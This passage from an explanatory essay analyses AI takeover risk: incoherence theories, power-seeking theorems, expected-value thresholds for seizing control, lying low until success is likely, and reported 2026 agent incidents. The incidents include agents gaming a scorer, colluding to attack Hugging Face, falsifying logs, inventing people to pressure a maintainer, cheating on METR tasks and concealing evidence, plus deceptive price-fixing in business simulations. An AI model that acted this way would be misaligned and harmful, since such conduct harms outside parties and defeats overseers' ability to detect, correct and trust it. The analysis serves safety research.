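Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, so the tests seem to have measured a real property of each model. But a model that stops measuring early may just be consistently careless, rather than pursuing conflicting goals. In the terms of the previous experiments, that carelessness could produce bias as well as variance.

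Sohl-Dickstein's formula also makes his theory less reassuring. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of the US Congress, one of the least coherent organisations in the survey. If Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would still gather resources and defend its position. Seeking power takes some coherence, but no more than any human institution has. A commenter adds that people sabotage themselves and still decide what happens to gorillas and trees.

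A commenter on a forum posting of Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* responds with a reductio. If more powerful agents were always less coherent, and could harm weaker ones only by being more coherent, then no weaker agent would ever have anything to fear from a more powerful one, which is plainly false. Sohl-Dickstein's claim is narrower. He expects incoherent systems to cause harm but thinks they are unlikely to pursue one goal to the point of human extinction.

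A superintelligence could be only so incoherent, because it would outperform people at long projects such as designing a chip, and a system that forgot its purpose every few hours could not finish one. Critics of the hot mess theory add that companies are deliberately training for this ability, and that the length of the tasks agents can complete has grown rapidly. One reply is that training reduces the total error without favouring either part of it. A superintelligence could therefore be coherent whenever it succeeded and still fail in unpredictable ways.

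A superintelligence might also be able to repair its own inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers on GPQA, the variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32. They point out that this method is hard to use for actions in the world, because a system usually can't reset the world and try again. But a superintelligence could compare many plans and choose one by vote before its first irreversible step, then check the result after each step. Sohl-Dickstein suggests watching for when intelligence and coherence start to rise together, as a sign that the more dangerous kind of misalignment has become more likely.

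### Accidents, stalls and unplanned takeovers

The most direct prediction is more accidents. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. An AI could cause such an accident without a hostile goal, and the amount of harm would depend on what it controls. A superintelligence running a hospital ward could kill a few patients, while one running the electricity grid could kill millions.

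A system without a stable goal is less likely to stall in one respect, because it has no reason to remain inactive. Its actions might cancel out, as when the hospital system admits patients in the morning and discharges them untreated in the afternoon. The company would get nothing useful from it, and the patients would be worse off than if it had stalled. The company would probably switch it off, which is an early stop by human decision.

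A planned takeover is harder for an incoherent system. If the plan required 20 steps and the system had a 70% chance of sticking to it at each step, it would complete the plan in about 0.08% of attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed in 82%. Many copies could make up for some of the difference, since 10,000 independent attempts at the lower rate would produce about eight successes. But thousands of failed attempts would be hard to miss, and people would have time to react.

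Sohl-Dickstein similarly says that incoherence will be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent system might seem cooperative until it turned on people. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* casts doubt on this, because a clever and coherent system could pretend to be incoherent. People might also get used to frequent small failures and stop investigating them, which would make the pretence easier.

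AI systems could also take over without any of them planning to. According to the same reply, Sohl-Dickstein later called it worryingly plausible that humanity would lose control of a collection of hot messes. The competitive pressure that Growiec and Prettner describe could lead firms to hand over decisions even to unreliable systems, as long as these were cheaper and faster than people. Even if each system's goals changed from week to week, people could no longer take the decisions back if every organisation depended on the others' systems. The AI researcher Lauro Langosco, whom the reply quotes, suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. By that test, a set of erratic systems that runs the food supply is more dangerous than a coherent system that controls a thermostat.

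## Seeking power and taking control

An incoherent system would struggle to carry out a planned takeover, but a superintelligence with a stable goal might take control because that would help it achieve the goal. In one version of the hospital story, the system locked the staff out to protect its total.

Omohundro and Bostrom expected such systems to seek survival and resources, but Tarsney notes that neither said much about power as such. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later made power central to the argument, calling it useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". The best-known recent advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the whole case in *The Problem*, a 2025 essay that both men reviewed. According to the essay, MIRI's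 research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

### Five premises

The argument for a deliberate takeover needs all of these to be true:

1. The system has a goal that extends well into the future.
2. It can make plans and adjust them.
3. Survival and resources would help it achieve the goal.
4. People stand in its way.
5. It is capable enough to win.

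MIRI supports the premise about goals by claiming that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps trying to win. But this kind of persistence isn't enough for the argument. Stockfish does nothing to stop its user from closing the program, because it evaluates only moves on the board and its goal ends with the game. A system could likewise work persistently on a bridge design for a year without having any goal for what happens afterwards.

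*Misalignment or misuse?* distinguishes closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, which have no limit in time or space. It predicts that developers will have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. A system meant to run hospitals for decades seems likely to have such goals, but that would result from what companies choose to build, and long tasks alone don't guarantee it.

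Some researchers also question the planning premise. They suspect that reinforcement learning will produce a bundle of competing habits, each triggered by a particular situation, rather than an agent that maximises anything. *Misalignment or misuse?* replies that training that reinforces habits can still produce a network that plans internally. It adds that planning is such a flexible way to solve problems that a system without it would hardly count as generally intelligent. It also argues that even a system made of habits might seek power, because training keeps the habits that work. The last argument is weaker because training would have to reward something that resembles seizing power.

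Whether resources help depends on the goal. Gallow, a philosopher whose critique appears below, gives the example of an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would just delay the delivery. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that even if some power is better than none, an extreme amount may not be better than a moderate amount, and seeking power may not be better than working on the goal directly. *Misalignment or misuse?* answers that more power keeps helping with an open-ended goal, and that a system able to do many things at once could gather power while working on its goal, just as people who are short of water still look after their health in other ways.

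MIRI argues that people would be an obstacle to a misaligned superintelligence because they use land, energy and matter that it could use for something else, and because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. It adds that even if people were no threat, fast-growing machinery could release enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

Agents can have power without taking it from one another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each therefore has complete power over the order. But people would reject a misaligned system's goal if they understood it, so they would be unlikely to defer to the system for long.

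To argue that the system would win, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to run simulations, plan each test carefully and use small machines or engineered microbes to speed up trials. It also expects a superintelligence to prepare several takeover attempts at once, since only one has to succeed.

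Making several attempts to take control improves a system's chance of success only if the attempts can fail separately. Ten independent plans with a 10% chance each would give about a 65% chance that at least one worked. If all ten relied on the same stolen password, changing it would stop them all. The system would still need electricity and chips after taking control.

### What the power theorems prove

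Researchers have tried to prove that power helps with most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that includes joint work, does this for *Markov decision processes*, which are simplified worlds with a fixed set of states. An agent's actions move it from one state to another, and each state gives a reward. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

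A small graph can illustrate the basic idea. An agent can accept shutdown or stay on. If it stays on, it can then choose between three other end states. All the end states, including shutdown, are permanent.

```
                          ┌── A
         ┌── stay on ─────┼── B
start ───┤                └── C
         └── accept shutdown ── off
```

Suppose the four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. The highest reward falls on A, B or C in 18 of the 24 possible orders and on "off" in the other 6, so staying on is optimal for three-quarters of the possible goals. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of three, the share would be 99%.

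The agent does not need to value survival for its own sake to avoid shutdown. For every set of rewards that makes "off" the best state, swapping the reward of "off" with that of A, B or C gives three sets that make staying on better. Turner proves general versions of this result and concludes that, in a range of reasonable situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids shutdown.

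He also extends the result to agents that are not optimal, as long as they are *retargetable*, meaning that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. If three times as many settings lead to A, B or C as to "off", most settings keep the agent on, even if it makes mistakes. The tendency grows with the amount of power at stake.

The agent's patience also affects how often it would stay on. Suppose each end state gives a random reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and the agent has to pass through an intermediate state with no reward to reach A, B or C. With a discount factor of γ, staying on is better with probability 0.75γ. A very patient agent would therefore stay on for about 75% of goals, and one with a discount factor of 0.5 for 37.5%.

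In the graph, staying on is also easier than a takeover would be. The agent can stay on without resistance and gives up only the option of shutdown. A real attempt to take over could fail, and even a successful one might rule out some futures, such as a peaceful partnership with people.

Tarsney points out that theorems of this kind depend on substantial assumptions about goals and environments. Turner's agent, for instance, adds up rewards over time. Another assumption is that the agent cares only about which state it reaches, not how it gets there. A system that preferred A to "off" might still accept shutdown if it disliked deceiving people and could stay on only by lying.

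The biggest gap is between possible goals and trained ones. In a statement about most reward functions, every possible reward function counts, including those no engineer would ever use. We can turn that statement into a probability only by assuming that training picks goals more or less at random, which engineers try hard to prevent. And if trained agents don't generally aim at their reward, as Turner himself argues elsewhere, the optimal policy for a reward function may not tell us much about how a system trained on it will behave.

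The theorems are more useful as a warning about mistakes in training. If training misses the intended goal and produces an unpredictable one instead, more of the possible goals favour staying on than favour shutdown. Turner goes further in his introduction and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, but this is his judgement about the real world and the theorems do not prove it.

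### What random goals would lead to

Tarsney and Gallow both ask what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its final goals. Tarsney finds that power is, in a limited sense, useful for most goals, while Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), calls the instrumental convergence thesis mostly false.

Tarsney represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a *lottery*, a probability for every outcome, and the agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. If position X offers every lottery that position Y offers and some others, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose X. If X extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Money or computing power might come close to extending the range this way. Survival also usually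 adds lotteries without removing any, because a living agent can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, so each position offers some options that the other lacks. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

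| Agent | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers X, because from there it can rule out the one bad outcome, while the other agent prefers Y. We can't say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goal. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power avoids this problem.

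Gallow's imaginary superintelligence, Sia, also has random desires. He proves that if she makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. This is true even if one act would bring her enormous resources, because she is as likely to dislike the result as to like it.

The odds change when one choice leads to others. Suppose Sia is offered ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If she can predict her later choices, she will take the first prize only if she prefers it to the other nine, and the probability of that is one in ten. Sia is therefore biased towards choices that allow more choices later, as in Turner's graph.

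Gallow denies that this bias amounts to a desire for power or even for survival. He imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With five rounds, she has six possible plans, and five of them begin with roulette. If she were equally likely to adopt any of the six, she would probably risk her life.

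The example shows that an agent can stay alive without having more choices, but it depends on the unusual rule that Sia has nothing further to decide once she is safe. In the real world, an agent that survives normally has more choices than one that doesn't. *Misalignment or misuse?* sets Gallow's objection aside because he deals mostly with one-off decisions, while a takeover would be a long sequence of decisions.

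His stronger objection is that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad similarly argues that even if power would make many of an agent's goals more likely to succeed, the agent may not be willing to sacrifice its other goals for power. To predict a catastrophe, he says, we also need a reason to think that the system would find the complete disempowerment of humanity acceptable.

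Tarsney agrees that we may learn little from instrumental convergence about agents in a world of many rivals, where none can expect to gain near-absolute power. But an agent with such power could bring about almost any outcome it wanted, so most agents would be tempted by it unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to get it. His disagreement with Gallow therefore matters less for a superintelligence than it seems to. Both leave open whether the benefit of taking control would justify the risk.

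### When an attempt is worth the risk

Suppose a system gets a value of S from a successful takeover, F from a failed attempt and C from continuing to cooperate with people. These values measure how well each result serves the system's own goal. If an attempt has a probability p of success, it is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. That is better than cooperation when

p > (C − F)/(S − F)

Suppose success at taking control is worth 100 to the system, failure 0 and cooperation 60. Trying to take control is then the better choice for the system only if its chance of success is above 60%. If cooperation is worth only 5, any chance above 5% is enough. A system that expects the company to retrain it next month may value cooperation that low, because little of its present goal would survive if it cooperated.

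The threshold also depends on how much the system gains from additional resources. Let x be the system's resources as a fraction of what a successful takeover would give it. Suppose x is 0.01 if it cooperates and 0 if it attempts a takeover and fails.

| Value of a share x | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| x (twice the resources are twice as good) | 1% |
| √x (extra resources matter less and less) | 10% |
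| x^0.1 (a small share is already worth a lot) | 63% |

A system that wants as many paperclips as possible is in the first row. If the hospital system's register has a ceiling and the total is already close to it, the system would need to be nearly certain that a takeover would succeed before attempting one, although it might still act to protect a total it had forged. What a misaligned system wants may therefore matter less than whether it could get most of it without a takeover.

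People can influence the other numbers. If C is 60, treating a failed attempt leniently enough to raise F to 20 lowers the threshold from 60% to 50%, while a punishment that reduces F to −100 raises the threshold to 80%. But many systems would have nothing to lose beyond their own shutdown, so it may be impossible to make failure worse for them. Better security would reduce p, and a credible promise to let the system achieve part of its goal would increase C.

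If the system cared about people, the harm a takeover would do to them would lower S, the value of a takeover to the system. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, partly because they may care at least modestly about people in other countries. Suppose this concern lowers S from 100 to 50. If cooperation is worth 60, the system won't attempt a takeover even if it is certain to win. If cooperation is worth 5, the chance of success it needs before trying rises only from 5% to 10%. Mild concern therefore prevents a takeover most reliably when the system is already doing well by cooperating. In other cases, it might only lead the system to choose a gentler method.

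A system may also cooperate now because it plans to take over later. Suppose an attempt now has a 50% chance of success, which is too low if success is worth 100 and cooperation is worth 60. The system expects the chance to reach 90% in two years, with a 10% risk that people replace it first and leave it with nothing. Waiting is then worth about 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, so the system cooperates for two years before trying to take over. MIRI says that lying low until there is a chance to seize power is such an obvious strategy that even fairly unintelligent people can manage it. If so, good behaviour by a system that has no real chance of winning is weak evidence of what it would do with one.

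### Keeping people prosperous for profit

Cooperation might be worth much more to a powerful AI than these examples assume. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that a selfish superintelligence could have good reason to leave people with most of what they need. Its example is an AI that doesn't care about human welfare, makes paperclips and wants zinc, which people own.

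If governments can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move their production to a rival that takes less, which gives each AI a reason to limit what it takes.

The AI may have no rivals, or people may be unable to leave. Thompson applies the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an *encompassing interest* to this case. A ruler who expects to tax the same people for a long time loses future income by ruining them. Let S now be what the AI gets from taking everything at once, s what it can take in each later year from people who have little reason to produce, and T what it gets each year from a moderate tax. With a discount factor of δ, the tax is at least as good when

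δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose the AI can either take everything, which gives it S = 100 now and s = 10 in each later period, or tax people and collect T = 40 every period. It taxes them as long as δ, the weight it gives the next period's payoff relative to the current one's, is at least two-thirds. At δ = 0.9, the tax is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, meaning that its δ is high, because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan.

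Thompson then considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People can refuse to produce more than they need to live on, and the AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so the AI may pay them in advance. If the trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30, the AI will pay them as long as its discount factor for the delay is at least 0.6. Thompson concludes that full predation requires that the AI be impatient and that people have no credible sanctions and no means of escape.

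This is an argument against destroying humanity, but a much weaker one against taking over. An AI that taxes people who can neither resist nor leave has already gained lasting control over them. Thompson accepts that his logic also covers slavery. He expects a patient slave-owner to provide food, healthcare and education, but only for as long as these increase output.

The argument also holds only if human work remains valuable. Thompson appeals to *comparative advantage*, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. A superintelligence might produce zinc faster than people can but have better uses for its time, so it would leave zinc production to them. MIRI objects that this reasoning fails once the stronger side gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it. People kept horses while they did useful work, but replaced most of them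 once cars were available.

Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by trading what they have, but not that the stronger party does best by letting the weaker one keep its property. Suppose taxing people brings the AI only 2 a year, because machines do nearly everything better. Taking their land and power stations brings 50 at once and then 5 a year from the machines it builds there. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the tax is worth 20 and taking the property is worth 95. A more patient AI has even more reason to take it, because the machines earn more each year than the tax does.

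The other protections weaken in the same way. Rival AIs have no reason to compete for people whose work they don't need. People can't gain much by refusing to produce zinc if the AI does at least as well by ignoring them as by trading with them, because it would then have no reason to pay, however long they held out.

Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could then pay it to do less damage, he says. But they would have to find something it valued, and they couldn't enforce the agreement. An AI that doesn't need human labour might still want the land.

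### Cooperation and avoidance in nature

Another argument for restraint comes from evolutionary biology and game theory. Species with conflicting interests seldom wipe each other out on purpose. Some cooperate, as when people protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Others avoid each other because fighting would do both more harm than good. People could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but swimming elsewhere is easier. Most species ignore most others. On this view, a superintelligence would probably also cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, since greater ability would make all three easier, just as it would make conflict easier.

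This argument correctly separates the ability to destroy from a reason to do it. But today's species are the ones that have survived, so counting their peaceful relationships underestimates how often the weaker side disappears. People have also driven many species extinct without hostility, by clearing the forests they lived in.

Greater ability reduces the resources needed both to avoid people and to fight them, but this doesn't make the two equally attractive. Suppose a superintelligence needs 1 unit of resources a year to avoid people, or 50 units once to eliminate them. With a discount factor of 0.9, avoidance takes a discounted total of 10 units and is the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes 100 units, so elimination is better. If new technology cut both requirements to a tenth, neither choice would change. The patience that makes Thompson's AI a moderate ruler could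 therefore make this superintelligence more dangerous.

Avoidance is most attractive when the weaker side can retaliate. The system may do better to leave people alone if they can sabotage data centres, at least until it can protect itself. But people who could build a rival superintelligence would be a lasting danger, which the system might prefer to remove permanently. It could do so without killing anyone, for instance by controlling the supply of chips.

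Once people are neither useful nor threatening, the system has no reason to cooperate with them or to attack them in self-defence. What happens then depends on whether it wants the things they need to live. A system that had spread through the solar system could lose little by leaving the Earth alone, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. But the system would start on Earth, and in its early years nearly all the metal, factories and power stations within its reach would be there, so sparing people would slow its growth when growth mattered most.

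A system that cared about people even slightly might accept that delay, or move its industry into space as soon as it could, but a completely indifferent system would have no reason to accept any delay.

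## What AI agents have done, and which failures survive repair

Nobody can test these arguments on a superintelligence, but developers already let weaker systems work for long periods with little supervision. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running programs or sending messages. Agents working alone have stopped halfway, bankrupted the businesses they ran and attacked organisations unrelated to their tasks.

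### Loops, bankruptcies and doing nothing

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, built a simulated vending-machine business called Vending-Bench, in which an agent orders stock, sets prices and tries to make money. In the first version, from 2025, every model failed in some runs. The Decoder reported that an agent would typically believe a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, then get stuck in a loop or abandon the business. Models that could take in more text at once had the same problem.

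The agent abandoned its vending machine after losing track of its deliveries, and a better memory might have kept the agent working. From the outside, the result looks much like the stalled hospital system, but this agent had not forged its earnings or concluded that nothing was worth doing.

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had 16 models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the cash left on the last day. The run ends early if cash falls below zero. The agent sets prices, buys advertising and pays for research, but it has to infer what customers want from sales records and social media. Customers' tastes drift and competitors keep improving.

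Each model had three attempts, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, with $12.6 million in its best run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million once and went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. A simple program with fixed prices and a few rules for spending made $15.8 million, but it had an advantage. Chen and colleagues picked its settings by trying many combinations in the simulation, and the models got no such practice.

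Some of the agents became passive. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and its best run ended with about $71,000. Claude Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base, then switched to collecting what revenue it could. It had no customers left by the middle of the simulation but still finished with $2.4 million.

This passivity may have been a reasonable response to the scoring. Only the cash on day 500 counts, so an agent that expects further business to lose money scores best by stopping. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers after day 420 in its best run and still came second. An owner who wanted a lasting company would be unhappy with both results. Like the hospital register, the score leaves out something the owner cares about.

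The software around the model also made a large difference. Chen and colleagues cleared each agent's history at the start of every simulated week, keeping only its instructions and a notes file it could edit. When they ran the two strongest models in Claude Code and Codex, their makers' own coding tools, the agents took far fewer actions per day and earned less. Some of the apparent laziness therefore comes from the software, and engineers can fix it without changing the model.

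Agents have lost real money too. Futurism describes an agent that ran a kiosk in a newspaper's office, starting with $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. A small shop run by Anthropic's own model also did badly at first. It began to do much better after Anthropic gave the model customer-management software and changed other parts of the set-up, but Anthropic still sees a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one.

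### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. An agent passes by using a specified weakness to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

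Many of the agents had accidentally received exercises that nobody could solve in the intended way. Within hours of making contact, they worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the exercise. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained by the wrong route, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer or falsify the record. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

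The incident bears on the idea that a system clever enough to cheat will cheat and then do nothing. Bach's joke about the Lebowski theorem applies almost perfectly, because the exercises could not be solved honestly and any successful hack was easier. Yet the agents stayed active, sending one another more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. A system that expects someone to inspect its forged score has a reason to keep working on the forgery, and the information it needs may be on other people's computers.

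We can't tell whether the agents wanted a high score for its own sake, because an agent that only wanted to complete its assignment would also have tried to get a passing mark. The incident therefore doesn't settle whether training on reward produces systems that aim at reward.

Some agents gave up their own chances in order to help the others. A few experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that carried them out, so other agents recruited volunteers, often ones with little working time left. Wijk and colleagues saw several volunteers crash, break or end their own runs while sending back useful information. Agents also seem to have disabled their own machines by mistake while testing new techniques.

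The idealised agent in Martin and colleagues' work places no value on anything that happens after its death, so it would not make such a sacrifice for others. The real agents behaved as if something beyond their own run mattered. Wijk and colleagues mention a general inclination to help "peers" as one reason that agents joined the attack, and this inclination may also explain the sacrifices. Recruiters also put considerable pressure on the volunteers.

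Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that one agent refused to take part after concluding that the activity was malicious.

The group was well organised in some ways. For a time, a single agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments, and agents agreed on rules for sharing equipment, though they sometimes came into conflict. Hundreds of agents kept a project going for days because others took over when some dropped out, which is relevant to the idea that incoherent systems can't carry out long plans. They did not find a general way to fool the scorer in the period the investigators studied. A large share of the runs ended early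 on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, and the attack then faded.

The numbers are estimates, because Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long records and gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. At least 96 of the records contained falsified entries. All of these entries were small tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and the investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

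### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller incident in a cybersecurity exercise it had run 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, across 10 runs, that targeted real people and organisations and went beyond what the test allowed. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

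We can't infer from these percentages how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but agents overstepped in other runs even though they had all they needed to solve the exercise properly.

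In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and none of the agents tried to escape from the test environment. AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception arose because the agent kept looking for a way to finish its task, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. But in both incidents, the agents sought only what seemed useful for one exercise, not lasting control over people.

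### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also makes it harder to know how capable a system is. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on what METR does with those attempts:

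| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluators leave out the cheated tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore shorter than 16 hours on the first method and longer on the other two.

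METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for an employer who wants working software. But a takeover would depend heavily on finding ways round restrictions, so the method may leave out the skill most relevant to judging whether a system could take control.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's faults were so easy to see. OpenAI avoids training on the model's written reasoning, so the model has less incentive to hide its intentions there, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection. In some incidents, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the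 investigators calls that attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

### Why this does not show what a superintelligence would do

The agents in the business tests failed mostly because they lost information and judged badly, problems that greater ability should reduce. The stalls described in theory affect a system that understands its situation very well and has nothing more to gain. Whether an agent remembers or forgets a delivery is therefore no evidence about whether a superintelligence would stall.

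The attacks are also a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave. The agents' goals ended with their tests, and people could switch off the machines they ran on. A similar agent with a fifty-year goal might have behaved perfectly in July and waited for a better opportunity. A superintelligence would also be much better at recognising a test. The frequencies come from evaluations with impossible tasks and missing safeguards, so they can't be used as probabilities for a system that nobody has built.

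The people in charge of AI agents repair the faults they can see, and this affects which kinds of misalignment are likely to last. Anthropic changed the set-up when an agent ran a shop badly. When AISI noticed the strange traffic, it stopped every run within an hour and withdrew access to its most capable models.

### Why owners keep systems that look valuable

If a hospital system stops answering requests, the company will notice within a day and retrain or replace it. It will have to do the same if the system erases itself. But if a system runs the wards well while it pursues a high total in the register, the company will keep it and probably put it in charge of more hospitals. Misaligned systems that look valuable are therefore the most likely to stay misaligned.

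Suppose developers build 1,000 systems that all have wrong goals. In each yearly review, owners replace 90% of the systems that have stalled, 80% of the erratic ones and 10% of those that appear to work well:

| Behaviour | Built | Left after one review | Left after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 600 | 60 | 6 |
| Acts erratically | 300 | 60 | 12 |
| Appears to work well | 100 | 90 | 81 |

In an invented example, systems that appear to work well make up 10% of the original group and 82% of those left after two reviews. Their share would rise with other figures too, as long as owners replace useless systems faster than useful ones. A forecast based on how often wrong goals cause stalls in the laboratory would therefore overestimate how often they cause stalls in systems with real responsibility.

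The argument doesn't imply that misaligned systems are more common than aligned ones. A system whose real goal is healthy patients also runs the wards well, so its owners keep it too. If nobody can tell the two apart, reviews don't change the ratio that training produced.

There are also jobs where a stall would look like success. A system that watches for outbreaks of a rare disease raises no alarm in a normal year, so if it stalled, its owners might find out only when people began to die. In most commercial work, though, the missing output would be obvious.

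Selection by profit could directly favour misaligned systems if misconduct pays, and some of Andon Labs' later tests suggest that it might. The newer Vending-Bench 2 adds complications such as hostile suppliers. Each run lasts a simulated year, and a model's score is its average over five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 dropped the deception that earlier models had shown, though it still fixed some prices, and it performed worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a rival's offer and, in other business simulations, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Claude Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers and set a record average balance of $11,182 (TechRepublic, *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, 2026),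 so an owner who looked only at the balance would choose it.

These comparisons don't show that the dishonesty caused the profit. The models differ in many other ways, and Opus 4.8 also did worse on a separate test, Blueprint-Bench 2. A participant in an online discussion suggests that a better comparison would measure how performance changes when the instructions forbid such exploits. Vending-Bench instructs the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. A real shopkeeper might also pay more in fines for price-fixing than they earned from it.

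Developers try to remove misconduct as well as incompetence, and Opus 4.8 is some evidence that they can make progress. But they can train only against the misconduct they detect. Suppose ten versions of a model cheat, and further training stops eight of them from cheating and teaches the other two to cheat only when nobody can detect it. The detected rate of cheating falls from 100% to zero, just as it would if all ten had stopped, which is why METR would not automatically treat a cleaner record as good news.

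### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

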